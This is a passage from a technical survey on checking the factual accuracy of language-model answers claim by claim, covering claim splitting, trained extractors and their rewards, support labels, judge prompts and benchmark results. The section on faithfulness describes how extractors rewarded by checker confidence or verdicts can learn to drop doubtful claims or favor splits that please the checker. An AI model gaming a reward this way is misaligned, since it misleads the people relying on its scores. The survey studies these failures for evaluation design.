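| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Splitting gave AlignScore a small gain with two of the three prompts, but on the same texts it cost MiniCheck between 3 and 9 points. The finest splitting did the most harm to the stronger checkers. Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for the change in accuracy:

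change = A(pieces) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here A is the checker's accuracy on the pieces or on the whole text, e is the chance that bad evidence spoils a single check, and E is the combined damage from bad evidence and bad splitting across all the pieces. If e is 5% and a weak checker is right 70% of the time on whole texts and 90% on pieces, splitting helps as long as E stays below 26%. For a strong checker that improves only from 88% to 92%, with the same e, E has to stay below 9%. Hu and colleagues did not measure E, so the formula can explain their results only after the fact.

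They also varied the length of the text by joining up to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers, then had GPT-4o split each text into a set number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Revising the claims can repair some of the damage. When a model checked FActScore's lists for the four kinds of error and revised them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above its score without splitting.

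Stronger checkers have not made splitting reliably useful. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance, at two to four times the cost. More recently, Liu and colleagues used a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as both extractor and checker on short claims. The model had an F1 of 86.2 without splitting, 85.9 with TriQua, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with plain triples. The main cause was the accumulation described above, since one rejected piece could cause the whole claim to be rejected. However, their test supplied the evidence for every claim, which favors direct checking because splitting can also help a search engine find the right page.

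Splitting numerical claims helped in an earlier study but hurt in a later one. *QuanTemp* (2024) reported that splitting raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, by 31.6%. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made the verdicts worse because questions about side issues misdirected the model's reasoning. Splitting also had little to add, since sampling several lines of reasoning already covered different aspects of a claim.

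The evidence given with each claim matters as well. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumors from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and annotators marked the sentences that bore on each one. Qwen3-14B then judged the rumors:

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumor and all its evidence | 0.564 |
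| Claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

The best result came when the model was given the correct label for every claim, which no real pipeline can supply. Without the labels, it did slightly worse than with no splitting. When Qwen's predicted labels replaced the correct ones, macro-F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, giving the model claims without labels or matched evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

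Akhter and colleagues conclude that a checker should abstain when it is unsure, because a wrong label does more harm than a missing one. This is plausible, but their results support it only weakly. A second checker was clearly worse than Qwen at labelling claims and abstained more often (on 35% of claims, against 16%), but it led to similar final verdicts.

Splitting can lower accuracy even when the checker is weak. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) tested eight published splitting methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Their average balanced accuracy on nine benchmarks ranged from 75.2 to 81.9, compared with 83.7 for asking the model for a verdict without splitting.

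### Training the extractor to suit the checker

If the best claim size depends on the checker, a system could learn that size from the checker's responses. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called dynamic decomposition, or DyDecomp. The method leaves the extractor and the checker unchanged and trains a small network, with 4.73 million parameters, to decide whether to split each claim in two. The extractor makes each split, and the new claims join a queue for the same decision. The process ends when the network splits none of the remaining claims.

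The reward for a split is the change in the checker's confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false":

reward = average confidence in the new claims − confidence in the original claim

Suppose the checker gives "Marie Curie died in Paris in 1934" a 45% chance of being true and a 55% chance of being false. Its confidence is the difference, 0.10. After the split, it gives "Marie Curie died in Paris" a 90% chance of being false and "Marie Curie died in 1934" a 95% chance of being true. Those confidences are 0.80 and 0.90, which average 0.85, so the reward is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75.

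Lu and colleagues chose confidence because the new claims have no ground-truth labels and because confidence tracked accuracy in their data (a correlation of 0.88). Their main tests used claims that combined two or four facts. Compared with four fixed extraction prompts, DyDecomp raised confidence by 0.07 on average. It also raised accuracy by 0.12 on claims from PerplexityAI, but not on claims from ChatGPT. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, checked against retrieved evidence, DyDecomp had the highest confidence of the five methods, at 0.64, and the lowest accuracy, at 0.65. The other four methods had accuracies between 0.81 and 0.89. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the checker, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which they consider too weak for the harder ChatGPT claims.

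Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, train the extractor itself, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each sentence, it finds the checkable content, rewrites it to stand alone, notes links such as cause or attribution, and then writes the claims. It first learns from 13,700 examples by a much larger Llama model. GRPO then trains it on about 2,300 labelled texts with the sum of three rewards, each between 0 and 1:

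- The format reward checks that a program can read the output.
- The checker reward compares MiniCheck's verdict with the true label of the original text.
- The checklist reward comes from a 70-billion-parameter judge, which asks whether each claim is checkable, relevant, complete with its qualifiers, clear about its references and free of additions.

The checker reward is

1 − (p − label)²

where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that MiniCheck gives to the claims, and the label is 1 for a supported text and 0 for an unsupported one. "She died in Paris in 1934" has the label 0. If MiniCheck gives 0.1 to the place and 0.9 to the year, p is 0.3 and the reward is 0.91. If it gives the unsplit sentence 0.5, the reward is only 0.75.

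The trained extractor reached an average macro-F1 of 71.75% over six test settings, compared with 69.76% for VeriScore's prompt, 65.91% for DyDecomp and 65.51% for FActScore's prompt. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters, given the new prompt but no extra training, reached 71.07%, so the main gain is that a small model can perform about as well as a large one. The comparison did not include a test without splitting. Hu and colleagues ran one on FELM with MiniCheck and got a balanced accuracy of 56.8, about the same as the trained extractor's 56.4. The two studies may have retrieved different evidence, but the result gives no sign that splitting helped on FELM.

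DecomposeRL, the method of Roy Dipta and colleagues, trains one 7-billion-parameter model to do the whole job. The model breaks a claim into questions, answers them from a supplied document and gives a verdict. GRPO trains it on 5,464 claims with the sum of seven rewards:

| Reward | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Format | The output alternates questions and answers and ends in a valid verdict |
| Verdict | The verdict matches the true label |
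| Question count | The number of questions is close to that in a split by GPT-5-mini |
| Diversity | The questions differ from each other in meaning |
| Coverage | A judge that sees only the claim and the answers reaches the true verdict |
| Necessity | Removing an answer makes the judge's verdict wrong |
| Joint quality | The questions are answerable and atomic, and their answers are correct |

For the necessity reward, Roy Dipta and colleagues first asked a judge how relevant each question was, but it rated nearly all of them about 0.9, including ones that led to a wrong verdict. They now remove one answer at a time and check whether the judge's verdict is right with and without it. A question scores 1 if the verdict is right only with its answer, 0.5 if it is right either way, 0 if it is wrong either way, and −1 if it is right only without the answer. The lowest-scoring question sets the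 reward, so several good questions can't make up for a misleading one. To measure joint quality, they multiply the three scores for each question, so a failure on any of them brings that question to zero.

After training, the model scored 86.3 on the nine benchmarks, compared with 83.7 for the untrained model giving a verdict directly. On two benchmarks unlike its training data, it scored 69.8, compared with 68.5 for the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning. Removing the necessity reward lowered the score on those two by 4.8 points and barely changed it on the other nine. These comparisons do not separate the effect of splitting from the effect of training. That would require training the same model on the same claims to give verdicts without questions.

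### Whether the trained extractor stays faithful

None of these systems gets its main reward for producing claims that match what the answer said. DyDecomp's reward depends only on the checker's confidence. If the checker were 90% sure that Curie *did* die in Paris, the split above would get the same 0.75. The small network can't write claims, so it can't invent content itself, but it can learn to favor splits that make the checker confident. When Magomere and colleagues ran DyDecomp on Bing Chat answers, it produced only 1.7 claims per answer. The checker accepted 94% of the supported answers but rejected only 8% of the unsupported ones.

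A reward based on the true label gives better protection. If the extractor changed "Paris" to "Passy", MiniCheck would accept both claims about Curie's death, so the verdict would no longer match the label and the checker reward would fall from 0.91 to about 0.15. But the same reward can favor dropping a doubtful claim. If a sentence is true and MiniCheck gives its two claims 0.9 and 0.4, the reward is 0.84, and dropping the second claim would raise it to 0.99. The checklist would not prevent this, because it scores only the claims on the list. It does guard against the opposite change, in which the extractor adds an obviously false claim to a sentence that it predicts is false.

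Rewarding the checker's verdict too narrowly can help on one dataset and hurt on another. When Magomere and colleagues trained the extractor without the checklist, using only the format and checker rewards, it wrote fewer claims. Macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on PerplexityAI sentences, which resemble the training data, but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on FELM. The full method scored 67.2 on FELM, still below the untrained prompt. In a blind review of 25 answers, three of the researchers found the full method's lists about as complete as VeriScore's, so there is no sign that it learned to drop many claims.

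DecomposeRL rewards questions that settle the verdict, and a single error is enough to show that a claim is false. A model that generated only a question about the place of Curie's death could therefore earn the coverage reward without mentioning the year. The question-count reward discourages this only partly, because it favors a certain number of questions regardless of their content. Such omissions are acceptable for a true-or-false verdict, but they would distort factual precision, which needs the true claims as well as the false one.

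Faithfulness therefore needs a separate test. *EAVer* (2026), which trains one model to extract and check claims, compares the extracted list with an annotated one and lowers the score for missing or extra claims. It matches claims by how similar their wording is, so "Marie Curie died in Passy" would probably match "Marie Curie died in Paris" and the extraction score would not fall. The mistake would affect a second measure, the share of unsupported claims that the model labels as supported, but it would be counted there as a checking error.

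Magomere and colleagues also tested their trained extractor with ClearCheck, a checker it had not trained with, and compared it with an untrained model using the same prompt. The trained extractor had the higher macro-F1 in five of the six settings, so most of what it learned was not specific to MiniCheck. The exception was Bing Chat, whose answers are long and contain more than 30 claims each. There the trained extractor scored 18.7 and the untrained model 24.9.

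## Deciding whether a claim is supported

A support label describes how a claim relates to the evidence, so a claim can be supported without being true. If the only biography in the prompt wrongly says that Marie Curie died in Paris, the correct label for "Marie Curie died in Paris" is "supported". If the biography stops in 1911, the evidence doesn't settle the question, even though the claim is false. Labels reliably indicate whether claims are true only when the evidence is accurate and covers the claim, and the judge reads it correctly.

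### Two, three or four labels

A two-label scheme separates supported claims from all others. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call a claim supported if at least one passage in the source supports it beyond dispute. A three-label scheme divides the remaining claims into "contradicted" and "not enough information". Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use four labels: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. The schemes would treat "Marie Curie died in Paris" as follows:

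| Evidence | Two labels | Three labels | Four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" | Not supported | Not enough information | Unverifiable |
| Vague: "Marie Curie died in France" | Not supported | Not enough information | Unverifiable |
| Contrary: "Marie Curie died in Passy" | Not supported | Contradicted | Non-factual |

The label "irrelevant" would suit a true remark that does not help answer the question, such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". However, Rehman and Yeh give credit only for claims labeled "supported", so the other three labels all have the same effect on the score.

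Claims are easiest to mislabel when the evidence is vague. Given evidence that someone died in France, a careless judge might accept the claim that they died in Paris, because Paris is in France. Evidence has to be at least as specific as the claim, so "died in Paris" would support "died in France", but the judge should reject the reverse. A prompt should state this rule and give an example.

None of these schemes has a label for passages that disagree with each other. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug with a recommended dose of 50 mg in a 2015 guideline and 100 mg in a 2026 one. The guideline may have changed, or someone may have planted a false page. The system looks for a specific event that explains the change and marks the conflict "unresolved" if the passages do not favor any explanation. A judge with only three labels has to accept one passage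 over the other or answer "not enough information", which hides the conflict.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use a second scheme, based on probabilities. Each claim starts at 0.5. Passages that entail the claim raise its probability, passages that contradict it lower it, and neutral passages have no effect. The claim is then labelled "true" above 0.5, "false" below it and "unverified" at exactly 0.5. Even weak evidence can therefore move a claim out of "unverified", so it would be more cautious to apply that label to a band around 0.5. Their system then has a model revise the answer, using the contradicting passages to correct false claims and removing unverified ones.

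### When the search finds nothing

The difference between "not supported" and "contradicted" matters most when retrieval fails. As before, T is the number of claims and S the number supported; C is the number contradicted. A developer could score an answer by the share of claims that are supported (S/T), the share that are not contradicted (1 − C/T), or the share supported among those that the evidence settles (S/(S + C)). The original Curie answer, with eight true claims and one false one, would score:

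| What the search finds | S | C | S/T | 1 − C/T | S/(S + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on every claim | 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Nothing on three true claims | 5 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Nothing on those three or her place of death | 5 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | undefined |

The answer is the same in every row. Factual precision, S/T, counts a failed search as an error in the answer. The share of claims not contradicted instead gives the answer a perfect score when the search misses the page that names Passy.

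Gaps this large also occur with real labels. The VeriScore annotations described earlier, which have many inconclusive claims and few contradicted ones, score 0.55 under the first formula, 0.97 under the second and 0.95 under the third. The choice of formula therefore determines whether about half of the claims appear correct or nearly all of them do.

In training, counting missing evidence as an error discourages the policy from stating true but obscure facts. Ignoring missing evidence lets the policy invent details that no page mentions, which is a problem for the contradiction-only rewards covered in a later section. Whichever formula developers choose, they should record how many claims were supported, contradicted, or lacking evidence, so that they can tell whether a low score comes from a bad answer or from a search that missed the evidence.

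### What to tell the judge about its evidence

The right instructions depend on where the evidence comes from. If the evidence is a supplied document, the prompt must tell the judge to use only that document. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) counts a claim as grounded if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. The prompt should also state that a claim the document doesn't mention is unsettled, even if the judge's background knowledge supports it. Finally, it should specify how much the judge may infer beyond what the document states outright.

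A **reference answer** is usually much shorter than a document, so the prompt must specify how to judge claims that the reference omits. The reference "Marie Curie died in Passy in 1934" supports one of the nine Curie claims, contradicts one and doesn't mention the other seven. If the judge counted those seven as errors, the answer would score 1/9.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that existing prompts that simply add a reference give the judge little guidance and improve only modestly on judging without one. It proposes telling the judge to choose whichever of two answers is closer to the reference in quality and content. A second version asks mainly about similarity in meaning and style. These instructions suit a choice between whole answers, but similarity is a poor test for a single claim. For example, "Marie Curie died in Paris in 1934" is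 false, yet it differs from the reference by only one word.

With **web search**, the judge receives pages of uneven quality. The prompt should specify which kinds of source to trust, what date the claim refers to and how to label a conflict. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues handle trust outside the prompt by assigning each passage a prior probability, such as 0.99 for reliable sources and a lower value for weaker ones. Nie and colleagues' system works without information about a source's reputation, but they acknowledge that it can't recover the truth if every retrieved passage gives the same coherent but false account. The choice of source can also change scores considerably, as a later section describes.

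The last option is the judge's **own memory**. *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (2020) uses a language model's memory in separate steps. It hides part of a claim, as in "Marie Curie died in ___", and has BERT, an early language model, fill the gap. A classifier then compares the completed sentence with the claim and labels the claim supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A modern judge without evidence also relies on its memory, but in one step that nobody can inspect.

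A prompt for a judge without source text should tell it to answer "not enough information" unless it recalls the specific fact, and never to present recalled text as a quotation. The results may still be poor, since the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested without source text scored only slightly above chance. A judge may also share the policy's factual errors, especially if both come from the same model family.

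Some pipelines check a claim against more than one source. Rehman and Yeh's judge, for example, receives the question, a reference answer, the retrieved passages and the claim. The prompt for such a judge should specify whether the reference answer or the passages take priority if they disagree.

### Evidence spread over several passages

Suppose one passage says that Marie Curie died at the Sancellemoz sanatorium, and another says that Sancellemoz is in Passy, Haute-Savoie. Together they contradict the claim "Marie Curie died in Paris", though neither does alone. A judge that compares the claim with one passage at a time would return "not enough information" for each.

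Ye and colleagues wrote a prompt for such cases, modelled on how students answer true-or-false questions in reading tests. The judge takes a claim through four checks in order:

1. The document mentions the claim's subject and object.
2. The document explicitly supports the claim's descriptions of them.
3. The document explicitly supports the relation between them.
4. The judge can infer anything still unverified from the document.

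In their example, a document says that ice can change into water and water into vapour, "and vice versa". The claim is that vapour can change into ice. It passes the first two checks because the document mentions both vapour and ice, and the claim does not describe either of them further. The document never states the relation directly, but the judge moves on from the third check to the fourth instead of rejecting the claim. There it combines two reversed steps, vapour to water and water to ice, and accepts the claim.

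Allowing inference helped the smaller Qwen3 model more than the larger one. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims labelled against source texts, the 4-billion-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 75.6 with all four checks and 73.4 when instructed not to infer. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 76.3 and 75.9. Keeping only the inference check lowered the larger model's score to 73.2, so looking for explicit statements first also helped.

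The judge can combine passages only if the search finds them all. Rehman and Yeh's system searches up to three times, uses what it has found to write the next query, and keeps the passages from every round. For Curie, the first search might return the name of the sanatorium and the second its location.

How the pipeline ranks claims can still work against combined evidence. Rehman and Yeh filter out doubtful claims with this score:

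R(claim) = the highest value, over all documents, of similarity(question, document) × similarity(claim, document)

Negative values count as zero. Because the score uses only the best single document, a claim that needs two passages may score low on both. With the filter set so that 95% of answers should contain no unsupported claims, it removed between 69% and 96% of the claims, depending on the model and dataset. The study did not measure how many of the removed claims needed more than one passage, so the formula may explain only a small part of the removals.

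### When the evidence conflicts with the judge's knowledge

A judge can find the right passage and still rely on its own knowledge instead. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For each question, they wrote one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. A judge that follows its reference should accept the matching answer and reject the other, whichever reference it receives.

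They made the replacements in two main ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as a different person. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. The table gives the accuracy of five of their thirteen judges on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Random swap: original reference | Random swap: wrong reference | Plausible swap: original reference | Plausible swap: wrong reference |
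|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched a random wrong reference. A small Qwen judge that reasons before answering accepted 93% of the matching answers, but it also accepted 76% of the answers that were true and contradicted the reference. If the reference says Curie died in Passy and a judge wrongly remembers Paris, it could reject an answer that says Passy or accept one that says Paris. If the judge's verdicts were used as a reward, either error would train the policy towards the judge's beliefs.

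The cause does seem to be the judge's own knowledge. When Lee and colleagues used a wrong reference that matched the answer the judge would have given, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Losses were larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for questions whose answers change often.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o lost 48.7 percentage points under the standard prompt when the references were wrong. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had overridden the reference. With plausible swaps, reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points on SciQ and from 10.9 to 2.3 on PopQA, a set of questions mostly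 about people.

Random swaps are an extreme test. One names Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, which a judge might reasonably take for a data error. Plausible swaps are closer to the outdated or mistaken references that developers are likely to have. Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation, but their results for newer judges are more encouraging, with GPT-5 losing at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The problem is more serious for the smaller, cheaper judges that developers may prefer when scoring thousands of answers in training.

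Developers can run a similar test on their own judge, for example by changing "Passy" to "Lyon" in a biography and checking whether the judge accepts "Marie Curie died in Lyon". The prompt can also include a separate field for suspected errors in the evidence, so that the judge can flag them without changing the label.

### Quotations that a program can check

Many prompts ask the judge to quote the passage it bases each verdict on. A program can then check whether the quotation appears in the evidence, without calling another model. For example, when Nie and colleagues extract facts from retrieved passages, their model returns the exact words that support each fact, and the system discards any fact whose quotation it can't match to the text.

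For a judge, the check could work like this:

1. The judge gives a passage number and a quotation for each "supported" or "contradicted" label. For combined evidence, it gives one quotation per passage.
2. The program removes differences in spacing, capital letters and quotation marks from both texts.
3. It searches for the quotation in the numbered passage.
4. If there is no match, it asks the judge again or changes the label to "not enough information".

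The match should be exact after the clean-up in step 2. Some programs accept near matches to allow for small copying errors, but a program that accepts 85% similarity would treat "Marie Curie died in Paris" and "Marie Curie died in Passy" as the same quotation, because they differ in only 3 of 25 characters.

Even an exact match shows only that the quoted words appear in the source. If a passage says "Early reports that she died in Paris were wrong," a judge could quote "she died in Paris" and pass the check. Requiring the judge to quote whole sentences prevents this particular error. A stronger check is to give a second judge only the claim and the quotation and see whether it reaches the same verdict.

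The label "not enough information" can't have a quotation, because it means the judge found nothing to quote. A judge that must quote the text for every other label may choose this one too often, since no program can catch the mistake. Developers can measure how often this happens by testing the judge on claims whose evidence they know is in the text.

Repeating the extraction does not solve these problems. Nie and colleagues run their extraction three times and record how often the results agree, but they note that this measures how stable the results are, not whether they are true.

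### How accurately models check supplied text

Ye and colleagues recently compared checkers on two benchmarks, using balanced accuracy as the score. LLM-AggreFact combines eleven datasets, and FacTax-Benchmark contains summaries of news and dialogue.

| Checker | LLM-AggreFact | FacTax-Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 77.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B with the four checks | 76.3 | 78.0 |
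| GPT-4o | 75.9 | not tested with the same prompt |
| FactCG, 0.4 billion parameters | 75.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on the larger model's outputs | 73.6 | 72.6 |

The four-check prompt made a general model competitive with a specialist, but most of that performance came from the model rather than the checks. With the claims already split, adding the checks raised Qwen3-30B by 0.4 points on LLM-AggreFact and 1.5 on FacTax-Benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 and 1.4 points. In many of the remaining errors, the judge found the right passage but rejected the claim over a small difference in wording.

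The type of text made a much larger difference than the prompt. Qwen3-30B scored 88.4 on one LLM-AggreFact dataset and 60.6 on ExpertQA, which has questions written by specialists. Its ExpertQA score was the best of any checker in the comparison. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but a developer still can't assume that a benchmark average applies to a particular kind of answer.

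### Claim-level error rates in system cards

AI developers publish some factual error rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) included rates for single claims and for whole answers. The news site Aigazine reported these figures from it:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
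|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and the grader was a model with web access. OpenAI had described a check of this type of grader in its original GPT-5 system card in August 2025. People independently assessed claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

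That check supports using the grader to find errors, but only weakly supports an exact error rate near 1%. If a grader wrongly rejected 1 in 100 true claims, a flawless model would appear to have a 1% error rate. Overall agreement does not measure how often this happens. A more useful check would have people review a large random sample of rejected claims to count false alarms, and a sample of accepted claims to count missed errors.

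OpenAI's later cards put more emphasis on difficult cases. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only one subsection on hallucinations, which covers performance on cases that users flagged, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section with the same title. Testing on flagged cases can show whether a new model repeats known failures. But users probably flag answers that look wrong, so an error rate on those cases would not be comparable with one on ordinary conversations.

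Anthropic reports how Claude Mythos 5.1 did on factual questions that it had to answer without looking anything up. The model abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net accuracy score. This evaluation counts each question once, so the result can't be converted into a share of wrong claims in a long answer.

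## Splitting the answer, the reference, both or neither

Every check described so far starts from a claim that the answer makes. When an answer leaves a fact out, the extractor has nothing to extract, so no label can record the gap. This version of the Curie answer is correct throughout but omits the 1911 prize:

> Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, discovered polonium and radium with her husband Pierre. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She died in Passy in 1934.

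It contains seven claims, all true, so its factual precision is 1. The original answer, which included both prizes but gave the wrong place of death, scored 0.89. A judge needs a list of what the answer should have contained in order to notice the missing prize.

### What each direction can detect

Suppose the judge has a reference, which is the original answer with "Paris" corrected to "Passy". It contains nine claims. The judge can compare the shorter answer with it in four ways:

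- Answer-side decomposition splits the answer and checks each claim against the reference. All seven claims pass.
- Reference-side decomposition splits the reference and checks whether the answer covers each claim. The answer covers seven of nine, missing the Chemistry prize and the fact that Curie was the first person to win two.
- Two-sided decomposition does both. *RAGChecker* (2024), a tool for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, works this way.
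- A holistic judge reads both texts and gives a verdict without listing claims. It may notice the missing prize, but nothing in the procedure makes it go through the reference fact by fact.

The share of reference claims that an answer covers is true recall, unlike R_K. The table adds a third answer, which is complete but also says that Curie had five children. She had two, and the reference doesn't mention them.

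| Answer | Precision (answer-side) | Recall (reference-side) | Harmonic mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the 1911 prize | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Says Paris | 8/9 = 0.89 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Adds five children | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0.95 |

Reference-side decomposition misses the opposite kind of error, so it gives full marks to the answer with the invented children. It does penalize "Paris", but only because the answer doesn't include "Passy".

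Matching the two lists is hard because a claim in one may correspond to several claims in the other. A reference might say that Curie won Nobel Prizes in two sciences, which is covered only by the original answer's Physics and Chemistry claims together. *LongRecall* (2025) points out that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of claims. Nine claims have more than 500 combinations.

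Comparing claims in pairs also takes many comparisons and can lose context. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that splits both texts and checks which claims entail which. With seven answer claims and nine source claims, it needs 198 comparisons. The paper also tests a single call in which a model reads everything and lists the covered and missing facts. In a manual check of 50 cases, the single call produced fully correct output 88% of the time and the pairwise method 48%. A third method, which turned the facts into questions and compared the answers, reached 66%.

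The single call still uses the source text, so the result favors simple reference-side judging over elaborate matching. The call was less reliable on long documents, where it sometimes failed to match a fact with a paraphrase of it.

### Four prompts compared

Xinran Zhang compared all four approaches in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. Each judgment took one call. The judge received a question, a reference and an answer, and returned "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". An answer that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

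The holistic prompt listed correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style bias as criteria, and told the judge not to split the answer. The main answer-side prompt did not mention completeness. The inputs and the amount of instruction were otherwise similar, but Zhang did not limit the length of the judges' output, and so reported token use as an outcome.

The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two answers per question, or 400 rows per dataset. One answer was always an exact copy of the reference, labelled as supported. The other depended on the dataset:

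- TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The second answer was a wrong one, usually a misconception, labelled as unsupported.
- ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings. The second answer gave half of the short answers and counted as partially supported.
- QAMPARI has questions with a list of answers. The second answer gave half of the list and also counted as partially supported.

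The table gives the percentage of rows each judge labelled correctly. Half the rows are copies of the reference, so a judge that called every answer supported would score 50%.

| Dataset | Judge | Answer-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
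| ASQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | not run | not run |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| QAMPARI | Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 99.5 | not run | not run |
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
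| TruthfulQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | not run | not run |

On ASQA, the holistic judge beat answer-side decomposition by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points and used fewer tokens. Reference-side decomposition beat the holistic judge by 12.5 to 21.3 points but used 28% to 29% more tokens. Nearly all of the difference came from the incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of them with the answer-side prompt, 46.5% with the holistic one and 87% with the reference-side one.

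In one case, the question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began in October 1928. The incomplete answer gives only the first date. With the answer-side prompt, Opus 4.6 rated this answer "supported" because its one claim is true. The holistic and reference-side prompts both led to a rating of "partially supported".

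The order is the same on QAMPARI, but the gaps are smaller. The holistic judge was right at least 99% of the time, probably because half a list is easy to tell from the whole one. Reference-side decomposition used 63% to 69% more tokens there for almost no gain.

On TruthfulQA, the answer-side prompt did at least as well as the holistic one for all four judges. The lead was clear only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6, which each did better with it on 12 questions and worse on none. One question was which side of the road you have to drive on, and the reference answer was that it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 correctly rejected the wrong answer, "the right side", with the answer-side prompt but called it partially supported with the holistic one. Zhang suggests that checking claims one by one helps a judge find contradictions, but did not test this explanation.

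On ASQA, two-sided decomposition performed between the holistic and reference-side prompts and used 71% to 74% more tokens than the holistic one. The judge had to combine two sets of findings into one label, and the true claims in the answer may have outweighed the missing ones. A developer who wants both measurements could run two calls and keep the scores separate, though the study did not try this.

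### Wording, output keys and length

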